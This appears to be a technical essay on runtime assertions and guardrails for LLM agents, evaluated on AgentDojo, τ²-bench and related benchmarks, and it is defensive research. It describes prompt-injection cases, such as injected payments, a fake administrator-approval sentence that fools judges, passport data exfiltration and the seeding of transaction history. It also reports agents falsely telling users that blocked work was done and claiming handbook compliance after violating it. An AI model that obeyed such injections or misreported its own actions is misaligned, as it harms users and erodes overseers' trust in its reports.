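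Better logging alone would not fix this, because AgentDojo's user sends one message at the start and never gets another turn in which to approve anything. STAC's users have later turns, but only 3 of its 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step. In 1,980 recorded runs of the original τ-bench, by contrast, customers average seven turns, and 52.5% of runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes a record. Those runs would suit a test of the confirmation rule, but τ-bench contains no attacks.

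AgentDojo and STAC also don't record when events happen, so nobody can use them to test a rule such as "consent expires after 24 hours". The team tried such rules on logs it wrote itself. This showed that the notation works, but not how often the rules would catch anything in practice.

A rule that uses more of the trace can be more selective. Kekatos and colleagues narrowed the payment rule so that it fires only if the recipient has not appeared in earlier account data. It then flagged 6 of 25 harmless banking runs instead of 11, while the share of successful attacks it flagged fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. Across 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the narrower rule flagged 75 fewer runs, a reduction of about 11 percentage points, and none that the original rule hadn't flagged. The paper reports a very small p-value for this difference, but the size of the reduction is more useful because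 a narrowed rule can't fire more often than the original.

Replays also show when a rule would have fired. Among the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule first fired before the final harmful call in 52.4%, at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. Early warnings typically came one call ahead. In STAC, a rule first fired before the last step in 11.8% of chains, at that step in 61.5%, and never in 26.7%. Blocking the harmful call is enough to prevent it, so rules that first fire at that call count in an assertion's favour, as do those that fire earlier. The 52.4% probably overstates how often the rules detected an attack early, because they also fire on harmless work and some early firings may have been triggered by the user's own request rather than the attack.

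In STAC, the rules missed 136 chains that end with an action outside the five categories, such as editing a spam filter or a calendar. Kekatos and colleagues also tested the rules on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, because most of the harm in R-Judge comes from what the agent writes, such as bad advice, rather than which tool it calls.

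Finally, a replay tests the software around the rules. Correcting two errors in how the team's program classified tools by name, one of them the "ack" mix-up described earlier, raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the benign firing rate from 31.7% to 29.3%. Other defensible ways of classifying the same tools gave detection rates between 69.0% and 79.9% and benign firing rates between 26.0% and 43.9%. A developer who knows the tools can classify them by hand and avoid most of this uncertainty.

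### Recording without blocking

Benchmark recordings contain invented customers, whereas record-only mode runs the assertions on real requests and current data. A reviewer compares each firing with the written policy and should also read a random sample of runs in which nothing fired, because missed violations don't appear in the list of firings.

If an assertion never fires in n harmless runs, the rate r at which it fires on such runs could still be above zero. The largest r that would produce no firings at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n. Seeing no firings in 300 harmless runs therefore supports a claim that the rate is below 1%, while 30 runs support only a claim that it is below 10%.

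Only the first firing in each recorded run reliably shows what blocking would do, because the rest of the run took place with that call allowed. For example, if the airline agent wrongly cancels a reservation and then books a replacement, an assertion may also fire on the booking, but the conversation might have gone differently if the cancellation had been blocked.

The labelled runs can later serve as regression tests, which check that an edit has not broken what used to work. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) describes a system that does this for agents written in Java. It stores recorded traces with the verdict each should receive, and replays them when a developer builds the software. For a trace that contains a violation, the test passes only if the checks reject it.

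### Comparing live runs

Reddy and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that blocking can help an agent complete tasks. They tried to prevent what they call silent wrong-state failures, which leave the database wrong without any tool reporting a problem. With gpt-4o-mini, these made up 78% of failures on airline tasks. Running the agent again is a poor remedy because the operator has no sign that the first run went wrong.

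They ran the 50 corrected airline tasks of τ²-bench with and without four checks. These were the cancellation check described earlier and checks on baggage changes, the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent had not read. Both conditions used the same software and a customer simulated by gpt-4.1. If a check crashed, the call went through.

The benchmark grades a run by replaying its tool calls on a fresh database that has no checks, so a blocked cancellation left in the record could take effect during grading. To prevent this, Reddy and colleagues removed the refused calls before grading, a step that matters to anyone repeating the experiment.

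| Agent | Successful runs without checks | Successful runs with checks | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 5 runs per task | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| gpt-4o-mini, 15 new runs per task | 231 of 750 (30.8%) | 323 of 750 (43.1%) | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2, 5 runs per task | 153 of 250 (61.2%) | 179 of 250 (71.6%) | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

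To get the intervals, they drew 50 tasks at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and calculated the gain for that selection. They did this 20,000 times and kept the middle 95% of the results. They sampled tasks rather than runs, which is right because five runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together.

The second row has three times as many runs as the first, but its interval is just as wide. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 tasks, so a team that wants a more precise answer should write more tasks before it pays for more runs. Reddy and colleagues call the gpt-5.2 result suggestive. It has no replication, and its interval nearly reaches zero.

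If the checks caused the gain, it should appear in the tasks where they fired. With gpt-4o-mini, a check fired in 26 of the 50 tasks. Success in those rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks it rose by 5.0 points, from 46.7% to 51.7%. Weighting each change by its share of the tasks gives the total:

(26/50 × 19.2) + (24/50 × 5.0) ≈ 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4.

A check that never fires cannot change a run, so the 2.4 points are probably chance variation. The checks may have produced the remaining gain of about 10 points. With gpt-5.2, success rose from 33.3% to 66.7% in the 18 tasks where a check fired and fell from 76.9% to 74.4% in the other tasks.

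The agent also became more consistent, which matters to an airline because each customer gets only one run. With checks, gpt-4o-mini succeeded in all five runs on 13 of the 50 tasks (26%), up from 4 (8%) without them.

Correctly blocking an action does not guarantee that the agent will complete its task. In one task, the agent failed all five times because it kept getting the same refusal from a check. With gpt-5.2, success fell in three tasks where checks fired. The retail control described earlier showed no gain.

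The experiment leaves open how much of the gain came from blocking and how much from the explanation that the agent received with each refusal. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, come closer to separating the two. They turned the τ²-bench airline policy into a gate and gave its information to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, in several ways:

| What the agent received | Average success |
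|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 39% |
| The relevant state, displayed | 52% |
| A notice that it could override | 49% |
| A refusal that it could not override | 54% |

Full enforcement raised task success by 15 points over no help, with a 95% interval of 4 to 26. Displaying the state achieved most of that gain, so information probably explains much of it. But only the binding refusal ensures that calls that break the gate's rules never take effect. The gate reduced the share of runs with a wrongful database change from 54% to 35%, and its rules did not forbid the wrongful changes that remained.

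### Auditing each assertion

A set of assertions can do well overall even if one of them is bad. Reddy and colleagues compared every blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution, counting a block as wrong if the solution made that call and right if it didn't. They audited their four checks and a fifth candidate check for basic economy fares. The last column shows how average success changed when they removed one check from the set of five.

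| Check | Blocks | Right | Precision | Change after removal, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

Together, the five checks were right in 257 of 320 blocks, or 80%, but the baggage check was wrong 40 times out of 42. Because that check was part of the set that produced the 12-point gain, a developer who looked only at the gain would have deployed it, and it would have blocked customers' legitimate baggage requests.

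The cancellation check's record is impressive, but its 161 blocks represent fewer distinct situations, because they came from repeated runs of the same 50 tasks and an agent may propose the same forbidden cancellation several times. Comparing blocked calls with a reference solution is also imperfect, since a call can be missing from the solution because the agent chose the wrong reservation. That is a mistake, but it doesn't necessarily break the rule the check enforces.

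Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation check accounted for almost all of the gain, but the removal test supports this only weakly. Removing the check lowered success by 2 points, far less than the 12-point gain, and the runs vary enough that a 2-point change could be chance. Removing the passenger check, which made no mistakes, raised success by 4 points. This may also be chance, or agents may seldom have finished a task after that check refused an action. An audit should therefore report a check's precision separately from its effect on completed tasks.

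Assertions that rely on a model's judgement need closer reading, because the same assertion can be wrong for different reasons each time. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a model that checks each proposed change against a list of requirements for the tool. In one airline run, it approved a payment because the agent claimed that a gift card held $200, enough for a $192 fare difference, but the card's balance was too low. In another, it accepted the agent's word that a flight existed on a certain date. The tools refused both calls, so both tasks received full marks and the errors did not show in the score.

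The same kind of check also blocked valid calls because it applied its list too literally. With Gemini as the judge, it required the agent to offer travel insurance again, with costs and benefits, to a customer who had already declined it. The agent completed that task in two of four runs with the check and in all four without it.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much harm such a judge can do on PM-Bench, where an agent has to recognise from free text when to do something it was asked to do earlier. They had a model decide whether the moment had come and refused any action it judged premature. With the agent Qwen3.6-35B, this gate refused about 22 actions per run, but 17 of them were due, so its precision was about 23%. The agent's success rate fell from 63% to 55%.

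An audit should also cover what the agent tells users after an assertion blocks an action. In Zhang and colleagues' own test of long projects, the software blocked 86 wrong actions by Qwen3.6-35B but didn't tell the model until the next turn. In 70 of those cases, the agent's message to the user implied that the work was done. When the software told the model in the same turn, the agent gave that false impression in none of 89 cases.

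### New tasks and newer models

Reddy and colleagues wrote their checks from the policy but measured them on the same 50 tasks throughout. Rerunning those tasks with new random seeds does not test whether the checks would work on other requests. It would be better to freeze the checks and then test them on new tasks, preferably written by someone else. The choice of tasks also greatly affects the result. On eight tasks where forbidden cancellations and similar errors were common, the gain was 30 points instead of 12.

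They found no second benchmark that met their five conditions: structured tool calls, tools that carry out forbidden actions, rules that code can check from the state, grading by the final state, and tasks that lead agents to break the rules. WorkBench, a set of office tasks, came closest, but its cooperative requests triggered only one of five checks. The positive result therefore comes from one airline setting. They also did not test whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have helped as much.

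OpenAI released GPT-5.4, a successor to gpt-5.2, in March 2026, and newer models exist. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on each airline task four times, with and without ToolGuard's published code checks. ToolGuard turns a policy into a check for each tool. In 24 of the tasks the agent has to avoid a forbidden change, and in 26 it has to make a permitted one.

| GPT-5.4 on the airline tasks | No checks | ToolGuard's code checks |
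|---|---|---|
| Average success, forbidden changes | 86.5% | 96.9% |
| Average success, permitted changes | 43.3% | 21.2% |
| Average success, all tasks | 64.0% | 57.5% |
| Tasks solved in all four runs | 46.0% | 52.0% |

The average fell, but the share of tasks solved in all four runs rose. With the checks, the agent refused forbidden changes more reliably, and 21 of those 24 tasks succeeded in all four runs, up from 18. The checks also halved success on permitted changes, but the last row hardly shows this loss because only five of those tasks had succeeded every time before, and five still did. An airline that looked only at four-run success would conclude that the checks helped, even though many more customers entitled to a change failed to get one.

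Kang, Yu and Hwang propose a system that competes with ToolGuard, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, the contrast with gpt-5.2's gain shows that results from one set of code checks don't carry over to another, even in the same setting.

Checks that use a second model did better in these tests. With GPT-5.4 as both agent and judge, PolicyGuard raised average airline success to 71.0%. It also raised the share of tasks solved in all four runs from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. PolicyGuide, which also tells the agent after each customer message what step is required next, reached 78% with Claude and 68% with Gemini. PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation, whereas Reddy and colleagues' checks need no model calls.

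With a new model, an assertion can also have almost no effect on the score. When Zhang and colleagues added their airline gate to Qwen3.6-35B, nothing changed, because only 3.5% of its runs contained a failure the gate could catch. Recovering from every one would have raised success by at most 3.5 points. Qwen3-235B, the model that gained 15 points, is far larger, so neither size nor general ability reliably predicts how often an agent will break a particular rule.

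Rare violations may still be worth blocking, and newer models do commit them. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents must follow a long company handbook. In one case, a plausible message asks the agent to process an employee's departure, but the handbook requires the agent to hold the request and refer it to someone. In every run the researchers examined, GPT-5.5 revoked the employee's access, requested the final pay and announced the departure on Slack, although it had already retrieved the facts that should have stopped it. Nearly every failed run in the benchmark ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook.

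### Counting violations that a score hides

Developers can also use assertions solely for measurement, by checking finished runs and counting violations. Most benchmarks check a run's final result. *AgentTrustCI* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to fetch a product only by its number but searches the whole catalogue first. The customer gets the correct description either way, so only checking the agent's steps reveals the extra search.

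*PolicyGuide*'s telecom tests show how large the difference can be. Two of its authors separately listed each task's required steps and their order, then reconciled the lists. GPT-5.4 attempted 40 tasks four times each.

| System | Passed the benchmark, of 160 runs (calculated) | Passed and followed every required step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 79 | 28 |
| PolicyGuard, checking proposed changes | 88 | 21 |
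| PolicyGuide, guiding each step | 142 | 90 |

Kang, Yu and Hwang's unguided agent passed the benchmark in about half of its runs, but it both passed and followed the procedure in only 17.5% of all runs. Adding a check on proposed changes produced a few more passes but no more fully compliant runs. Much of a telecom procedure is diagnosing a fault and giving instructions, which happens before there is any change to check.

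A count of violations is a poor measure of risk unless it accounts for their severity. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that compares finished runs with the agent's instructions, and applies it to τ²-bench runs with perfect scores. Most of the violations it found in Claude's runs, 449 of 723, were messages in which the agent both wrote to the customer and called a tool. The instructions forbid this, but it often does no harm. Another 11 were calculations that the agent did without the required calculator, and these could produce a wrong charge.

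Researchers can use the same set of assertions to compare safeguards. Sankar and colleagues replayed 1,390 τ²-bench runs per system through LeanGuard's formal rules and counted those in which a forbidden call had taken effect. There were 28 such runs without a guard, 22 with ToolSafe, a trained model that judges each call, and 36 with Progent's symbolic rules. Chance could explain both differences from the unguarded agent. LeanGuard had no such runs, which follows from its design.

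The model judge mentioned earlier gives a very different count: it flagged 9.7% of the unguarded runs, while the replay found violations in 2.0%. The replay's figure is a lower bound, and the judge's includes mistakes. Sankar and colleagues sorted the judge's objections to calls that LeanGuard had allowed, in the runs where refusals came with reasons:

| The judge's objection | Calls |
|---|---|
| Missing consent, although the software had recorded a confirmation | 38 |
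| A breach that depends on facts the judge did not see, such as whether the customer was abroad | 22 |
| The order in which the agent handled the customer's requests | 14 |
| A transfer to an employee | 11 |
| Missing consent for an action whose confirmation the formal rules do not require | 7 |
| Other | 5 |

The second row mostly reflects information the judge lacked, and the third concerns something the policy does not regulate. The transfers point to a real gap, because the written policy limits them but the formal rules do not. The first row may or may not reflect a real gap, because the simulated confirmation screen sometimes recorded approvals incorrectly. The judge was also one of the five models tested, so it graded some of its own runs.

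Neither count is the true number of violations, but a developer can use the disagreements to decide where to look. A reader can attribute each one to a missing rule, a fact that the judge should receive, or faulty evidence. The developer should then keep some of the measuring rules separate from the blocking rules, and preferably have someone else write them from the same policy. Otherwise, when both sets contain the same wrong rule, such as the basic economy rule that also forbade permitted cabin upgrades, its mistakes will be counted as successes.

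## Combining assertions with input and output guardrails

A developer can choose the kind of check for a rule based on the information needed to tell whether an action breaks it. If the call's arguments, a database record or the log of earlier events is enough, the rule belongs in an assertion. If the answer depends only on what a text means, the rule belongs in a classifier or a judge model. If a rule needs both kinds of information, an assertion can call a classifier for the fact that code can't compute.

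| Airline rule | What decides it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| At most five passengers per booking | The call's arguments | Assertion |
| No cancellation once the customer has flown part of the trip | Flight data | Assertion |
| The customer has confirmed this exact change | The log of confirmations | Assertion |
| Insurance must cover the reason for cancelling | The booking record and the customer's explanation | Assertion that calls a classifier |
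| No compensation unless the customer explicitly asks | The customer's message, before one particular tool call | Assertion that calls a classifier |
| The agent tells the customer nothing that the customer or a tool did not supply | The meaning of the reply | Output guardrail |
| The agent follows no orders hidden in a booking note | The meaning of a tool result | Input guardrail, with assertions to limit the damage if it fails |
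| The agent asks about the customer first and the trip second | The meaning and order of its questions | Prompt, or a redesigned conversation |

Most of the airline's rules fall into the first group. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) judged that ordinary code could enforce 42 of the 51 requirements they found in τ²-bench's airline policy. Across that policy and two others, for an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant, they judged 74% of requirements enforceable this way. Only 5 of those 93 enforceable requirements needed temporal logic or tracking where information came from.

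The requirements that code could not enforce concerned how the agent speaks, whether it invents information, whether it follows a procedure, and whether it uses common sense. A developer can sometimes reword such a rule so that code can check it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This check is exact, but it also blocks compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back for this delay", so a classifier that recognises requests for compensation is probably the better choice here.

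The 74% applies to agents with one well-defined job. Among 80 safety and security benchmarks, Hong and colleagues found only seven with requirements specific enough to verify. Five of the seven stated general rules instead of rules for single tasks, and all five covered specialised agents. A general-purpose assistant with open-ended tasks would have fewer rules that anyone could write as code, and would depend more on classifiers. A language model wrote the medical policy, so the rules in it may differ from those of a real hospital.

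### Personal data and unapproved recipients

Ray's rule against emailing personal data to an unapproved recipient combines an exact test of the recipient with a semantic predicate about the content. With a judge's risk score and a threshold θ, the assertion is:

```
def check_email(recipients, content):
    if all(r in APPROVED for r in recipients):
        return ALLOW
    if risk_score(content) >= THETA:
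        return REJECT("possible personal data, unapproved recipient")
    return ALLOW
```

The list `recipients` has to include everyone in CC and BCC, and `content` has to include attachments. Otherwise the agent could break the rule without failing the assertion.

Running the exact test first reduces false blocks. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 harmless emails, 900 of them to approved recipients, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless texts. A guardrail that screens every email would block about 100. The assertion runs the judge only on the 100 emails to other recipients and would block about 10. It misses no additional violations, because an email to approved recipients cannot break this rule.

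The developer could also drop the judge and block every email to an unapproved recipient. If the list of approved recipients is correct, this stops every violation, but it also blocks all 100 harmless emails to new contacts. It would suit an agent that writes only to colleagues.

### Calibrating the judge

The judge's threshold should come from labelled examples. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that chooses a threshold with a guarantee attached. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, give its formula for the arguments of tool calls. Applied only to labelled violations, as in Ray's tests, the method works as follows. Let n be the number of labelled violations, k(θ) the number of them that score below θ and would get through, and δ the highest acceptable miss rate. The developer picks the largest θ for which

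(k(θ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ δ.

Adding 1 counts the next, unseen violation as a miss. With 99 labelled violations and a target of 5%, k(θ) + 1 can be at most 5, so the threshold may let up to four of the 99 through.

The guarantee is that the chance of missing a new violation is at most δ, averaged over possible sets of labelled examples. It requires new violations to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of cases. It does not limit how many harmless emails the judge will block. Because the guarantee is an average, a particular set of examples can still produce a threshold that misses more than a fraction δ of new violations. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a stronger version that holds with high probability for the set actually drawn, but it requires a stricter threshold and usually more examples.

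Calibration can also end in blocking everything if there are too few labelled violations, because the left side of the formula is still 1/(n + 1) when none of them gets through. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 labelled violations, and a 1% target needs 99. Ray's judges had only 17 or 18 for calibration, so the left side could not go below 5.6% or 5.3%, and at a 5% target they all blocked everything.

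Long runs require far more data. To keep the chance of any violation in a 20-step run below 5%, Ray's step-by-step method divides the target by 20. Each step then has a target of 0.25%, which requires 399 labelled violations. Calibrating on whole runs avoids this division but requires labelled runs instead of labelled actions.

More data doesn't help if the judge gives some violations very low scores. If five of the 99 violations score lower than almost every real email, a 5% target forces the threshold down to the fifth-lowest violation score, and the assertion blocks nearly all the harmless emails too.

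An average over a whole tool call can hide failures in the fields that matter most. In Rahman and colleagues' data, destination fields, which determine where an action goes (such as recipients and accounts), made up about 12% of all fields. If violations are concentrated there, a limit of 1% over all fields permits a violation rate of about 8% (1%/0.12) in those fields. On InjecAgent, a set of prompt-injection attacks, a check with a 10% limit over all fields allowed every attacked destination field but stayed well within its limit, because only 2.9% of all fields were both tampered with and allowed.

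They therefore set a separate threshold for each type of field. With a 1% limit on violations in destination fields, six models had violation rates of 0.0% to 0.3% in those fields. Their utility scores were only 9% to 15%, even though the detector in this test had access to the attacker's text. Passwords and other credentials were too rare to certify at 1%. Where a list of approved recipients exists, looking up the address avoids this problem.

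The percentage in such a guarantee also depends on which fields are counted. Rahman and colleagues' main measure divides missed violations by all fields, attacked or not. If attackers tamper with only 1% of fields, a check that stops nothing still scores 1%. This matters little in their benchmarks, where most fields are attacked, but it would matter a great deal in ordinary customer service. They also divide by attacked fields alone, which gives a figure that doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

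A change in the inputs can void the guarantee. A 16-token sentence claiming an administrator's approval misled 8 of Ray's 11 judges, raising their miss rates at a fixed threshold by 20 to 60 percentage points. Ray's bound for a single action adds the largest possible rise to the target, so a guaranteed limit of 5% becomes 25% at best. Calibrating to a stricter target can compensate only if the rise is smaller than the original target, and here it was larger.

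Inputs can also change without an attacker, for example when the airline starts selling hotel rooms. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) uses rolling windows of 60 runs to estimate when labelled data are becoming weak evidence for the current threshold. It does not claim exact control after such a change, so the developer still has to label new examples and recalibrate.

### NOMOS against other defences

Yu and colleagues compared the rules compiled by NOMOS with several other defences in AgentDojo's banking setting. The agent in every condition was gemma-4-26B-A4B, which also drafted the rules. Each condition had 288 attacked runs and 48 harmless runs. The harmless runs were 16 tasks run three times each.

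| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Marking untrusted text with delimiters | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Filtering tools for each task | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent, with generated rules | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

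The two defences that change only the prompt do little harm to performance on harmless tasks, but they do not block an injected action if the model still attempts it. Filtering removes tools before the task starts, sometimes including one the user's task needs, which explains its loss of 20.8 points on harmless tasks. NOMOS lost 8.3 points, but with so few tasks, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1.

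NOMOS enforced three rules in this test. A payment may go only to someone the user has named or who appears in the transaction history, a new password must come from the user, and the user must have asked for a change. In 122 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent tried to make a call containing the attacker's account or password. The software refused it every time, and the zero depended on those refusals.

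The injections still had an effect. In 8 runs the agent followed an injected order to pay but sent the money, $710 in total, to someone in the user's transaction history. The rules allowed these payments, and the benchmark didn't count them as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote the banking policy themselves and revised it after seeing harmless runs. None of the other defences in the table is a trained injection classifier, so the comparison doesn't show how one would have performed.

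The results in AgentDojo's other settings show where rules of this type become expensive:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded, without and with NOMOS | Harmless tasks completed, without and with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | 70.5%, 0.0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3%, 0.0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |

In Slack, a user may ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted. The agent then has to open a link it found in a message, and many injections contain instructions to do the same. A rule that permits only links the user has named blocks both the injection and the legitimate request. For payments, users usually name the recipient or have paid them before, so the same kind of rule interferes much less with legitimate requests.

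Of the five attacks that succeeded in the travel setting, four only required the agent to recommend a place in its reply. There was no tool call to refuse, so only a check on the reply could have stopped them. In another travel run, with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, an injection got the agent to send the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named for a different purpose. The recipient passed the test because the test accepted any address the user mentioned, and nothing examined the content. An assertion like `check_email` that compares the recipient with a company list would have consulted a judge unless the address was on the list.

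### How much a second layer adds

Suppose an attack succeeds only if it gets past both a classifier and the assertions. Let c be the share of attacks that the classifier misses and a the share that no assertion stops. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the share that gets through is c × a.

Llama Guard's miss rate on AgentDojo texts, 46%, can serve as c. For a, a suitable figure is 30%, roughly the share of successful AgentDojo attacks in which none of Kekatos and colleagues' general rules fired. These come from different selections of AgentDojo material, so the result is an illustration and not a forecast:

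0.46 × 0.30 = 0.138, or 13.8%.

Without independence, the share depends on how often the classifier misses the particular attacks that the assertions miss:

share that gets through = a × P(classifier misses, given that no assertion stops the attack).

| Of the attacks that no assertion stops, the classifier misses | Attacks that get through both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 46% (independent failures) | 13.8% |
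| 80% | 24% |
| 100% (failures coincide) | 30% |

The classifier adds nothing in the last row. In general, the share is at least the larger of 0 and c + a − 1, and at most the smaller of c and a. Ray applies the same limits to several judges that can each block an action.

Attackers push the combined miss rate towards the bottom of the table, because they can look for messages that pass both checks. An injection that only asks for a hotel recommendation may well pass both, since it involves no forbidden call and no offensive text. Multiplying two published miss rates assumes, without testing, that the layers fail independently, so a tester has to run the same attacks against both layers and count the ones that neither stops to learn the true rate.

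Each kind of risk should also have its own calculation. A text classifier that detects injections well still can't catch the airline's ineligible cancellations, because the text doesn't show whether a booking is eligible.

False blocks add up as well. If the classifier interrupts 10% of harmless runs and the assertions 5%, the two together interrupt between 10% and 15%, and 14.5% if their errors are independent. A second layer is worth the extra interruptions if it catches attacks that the first misses.

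### Verdicts that can be indeterminate

When code and a model both check an action, the software needs a rule for combining their results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) proposes that a mechanical rejection always outweighs a model's approval. A change has to pass both checks, and the mechanical ones run first so that the model never evaluates a change that code would reject anyway. Wahi developed this approach for systems that rewrite their own prompts, but it makes sense for tool calls too. For example, if a database shows that a flight has already left, a model judge that finds the customer's story convincing should not be able to override it.

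A model may also fail to give a usable answer. In one of Wahi's prototypes, software revised the prompt for a model judge that rated code from 1 to 5. One proposed change deleted all the grading instructions. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the surrounding program silently recorded every rating as 3. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty prompt.

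Song avoids such defaults by adding a third verdict, "indeterminate". Coded assertions check properties such as format, permissions and whether a cited source exists, while a model grades the rest against a written rubric. A run passes only if both parts pass. If the model cannot reach a conclusion, the verdict is indeterminate. This counts as a failure for safety rules and for rules about when the agent must hold back. For quality rules, Song leaves the run out of the calculation and reports it separately.

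Reporting indeterminate runs separately matters because the pass rate excludes them. If 20 of 100 runs are indeterminate and 76 of the other 80 pass, the pass rate is 95%, although only 76 of the 100 runs have been shown to be good. An unreliable grader could therefore make an agent look better.

Song also distinguishes four results of looking up a fact: the software found a value, found nothing, failed to complete the search, or found a value that is out of date. "Found nothing" means "no" only if the source is complete. The email rule shows how these distinctions work before an action:

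| Recipient lookup | Judge's answer on the content | Verdict | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | Not needed | Pass | Send |
| Not on the list | No personal data | Pass | Send |
| Not on the list | Personal data | Fail | Refuse |
| Not on the list | No usable answer | Indeterminate | Hold for an employee |
| Search failed | No personal data | Pass | Send |
| Search failed | Personal data, or no usable answer | Indeterminate | Hold for an employee |

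In the fifth row, the software can send the email despite the failed search, because an email without personal data can go to any recipient. The decision then depends entirely on the judge, so a cautious operator may prefer to hold these emails too.

### Setting up both kinds of check

Existing toolkits mostly check text. NeMo Guardrails uses judge models to enforce its conversation rules. LlamaFirewall, another open-source system, combines a classifier for prompt injections with a language model that checks for signs that the agent has departed from its task. As Yu and colleagues point out, programs that filter text and programs that check tool calls govern different things, so a developer can use them together.

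Hong and colleagues added the assertions by changing the tools the agent could see. The agent reached every tool through a server that used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They wrapped the original tools on that server in code that checked each call before the tool ran. In τ²-bench, 6 of the 16 tools needed an extra argument for these checks. For instance, the cancellation tool also required the customer's user ID so that the code could compare it with the owner of the booking.

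In Song's constructed example, a gateway applies both kinds of check to an agent that approves product reviews. The gateway gives the agent only two tools for acting on a review, one to publish it and one to send it to a person, so the agent can't alter a customer's words. Reviews go to a person if they contain personal data or the agent is unsure about them. This rule needs a classifier, while the limit on tools needs no judgement. If the policy service is down, the review stays pending.

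### The case against more assertions

Every assertion adds code to maintain. Song observes that many changes affecting an agent come from outside the team that runs it, such as when a provider retires a model, a policy owner revises a rule or another department changes a database field. Any of these can make a correct assertion wrong. Song's remedy is to give each rule a permanent number that every test and runtime check refers to. When the airline changes its baggage policy, a developer can find everything that depends on the old version. An automated check can also report any rule that has no test.

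A rule in a prompt needs the same updates, and a mistake there is harder to notice. Assertions can also be reused with a different model. Yu and colleagues compiled ten airline rules into assertions with gemma-4-26B and used them unchanged with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent. Task success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, and the share of data-changing calls that violated a rule fell from 86.9% to 7.1%. The 7.1% figure is imprecise because the agent made only 28 such calls in 250 runs. Neither model is among the strongest available, so the gain may be smaller with a model that breaks fewer rules to begin with.

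Hong and colleagues found that assertions did not make agents less useful, contrary to another of the critics' arguments. In the airline setting, the success rate rose from 36% to 48% with GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% with GPT-5, though chance could explain both changes. For the in-car assistant, it rose from 59% to 72%, which chance is unlikely to explain. The researchers suggest that a refusal gives the agent a reason to look for a permitted solution instead of finishing with the wrong result.

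That reply is sound for these agents but not in every setting, as NOMOS's 76-point loss in Slack shows. Even a sensible rule can block a legitimate action. In one airline run with NOMOS, a customer confirmed a booking, but the agent's first attempt to make it failed because of a formatting error. The software treated the confirmation as already used and blocked the second attempt. The agent could have asked for confirmation again, but it told the customer there was a system restriction and transferred the case to an employee.

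Usefulness also depends on whether a task counts as a success when the agent broke a rule to complete it. In retail, NOMOS reduced task success slightly, from 52.4% to 50.2%. The share of runs that succeeded without breaking a rule rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, because many of the successes without NOMOS had involved a change the customer had not separately confirmed. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the share without NOMOS is 47.1% instead of 41.0%, and the gain nearly disappears. The airline has to decide what its confirmation rule means before it can tell whether the assertion helps.

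The danger of false confidence is harder to address. In Hong and colleagues' test, 20% of GPT-5's airline runs broke a rule that code could enforce when there were no assertions, and none did with assertions. But, as with LeanGuard, the zero follows from the design, and it leaves out the nine requirements that code could not enforce. The check on who owns a booking may also be weaker than it looks, because the model fills in the user number. An agent that has read another customer's booking could copy the owner's number from it and pass the check. Taking the number from the customer's login would close this gap.

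Attackers may also be able to change the data that a correct rule relies on. Yu and colleagues warn that someone could send the user a small payment, appear in the transaction history and so become a permitted recipient. AgentDojo's injections can only edit text in existing records, so the zero in the banking test does not cover this attack. Counting only outgoing payments, or asking the user to confirm a recipient they have never paid, would make the attack harder.

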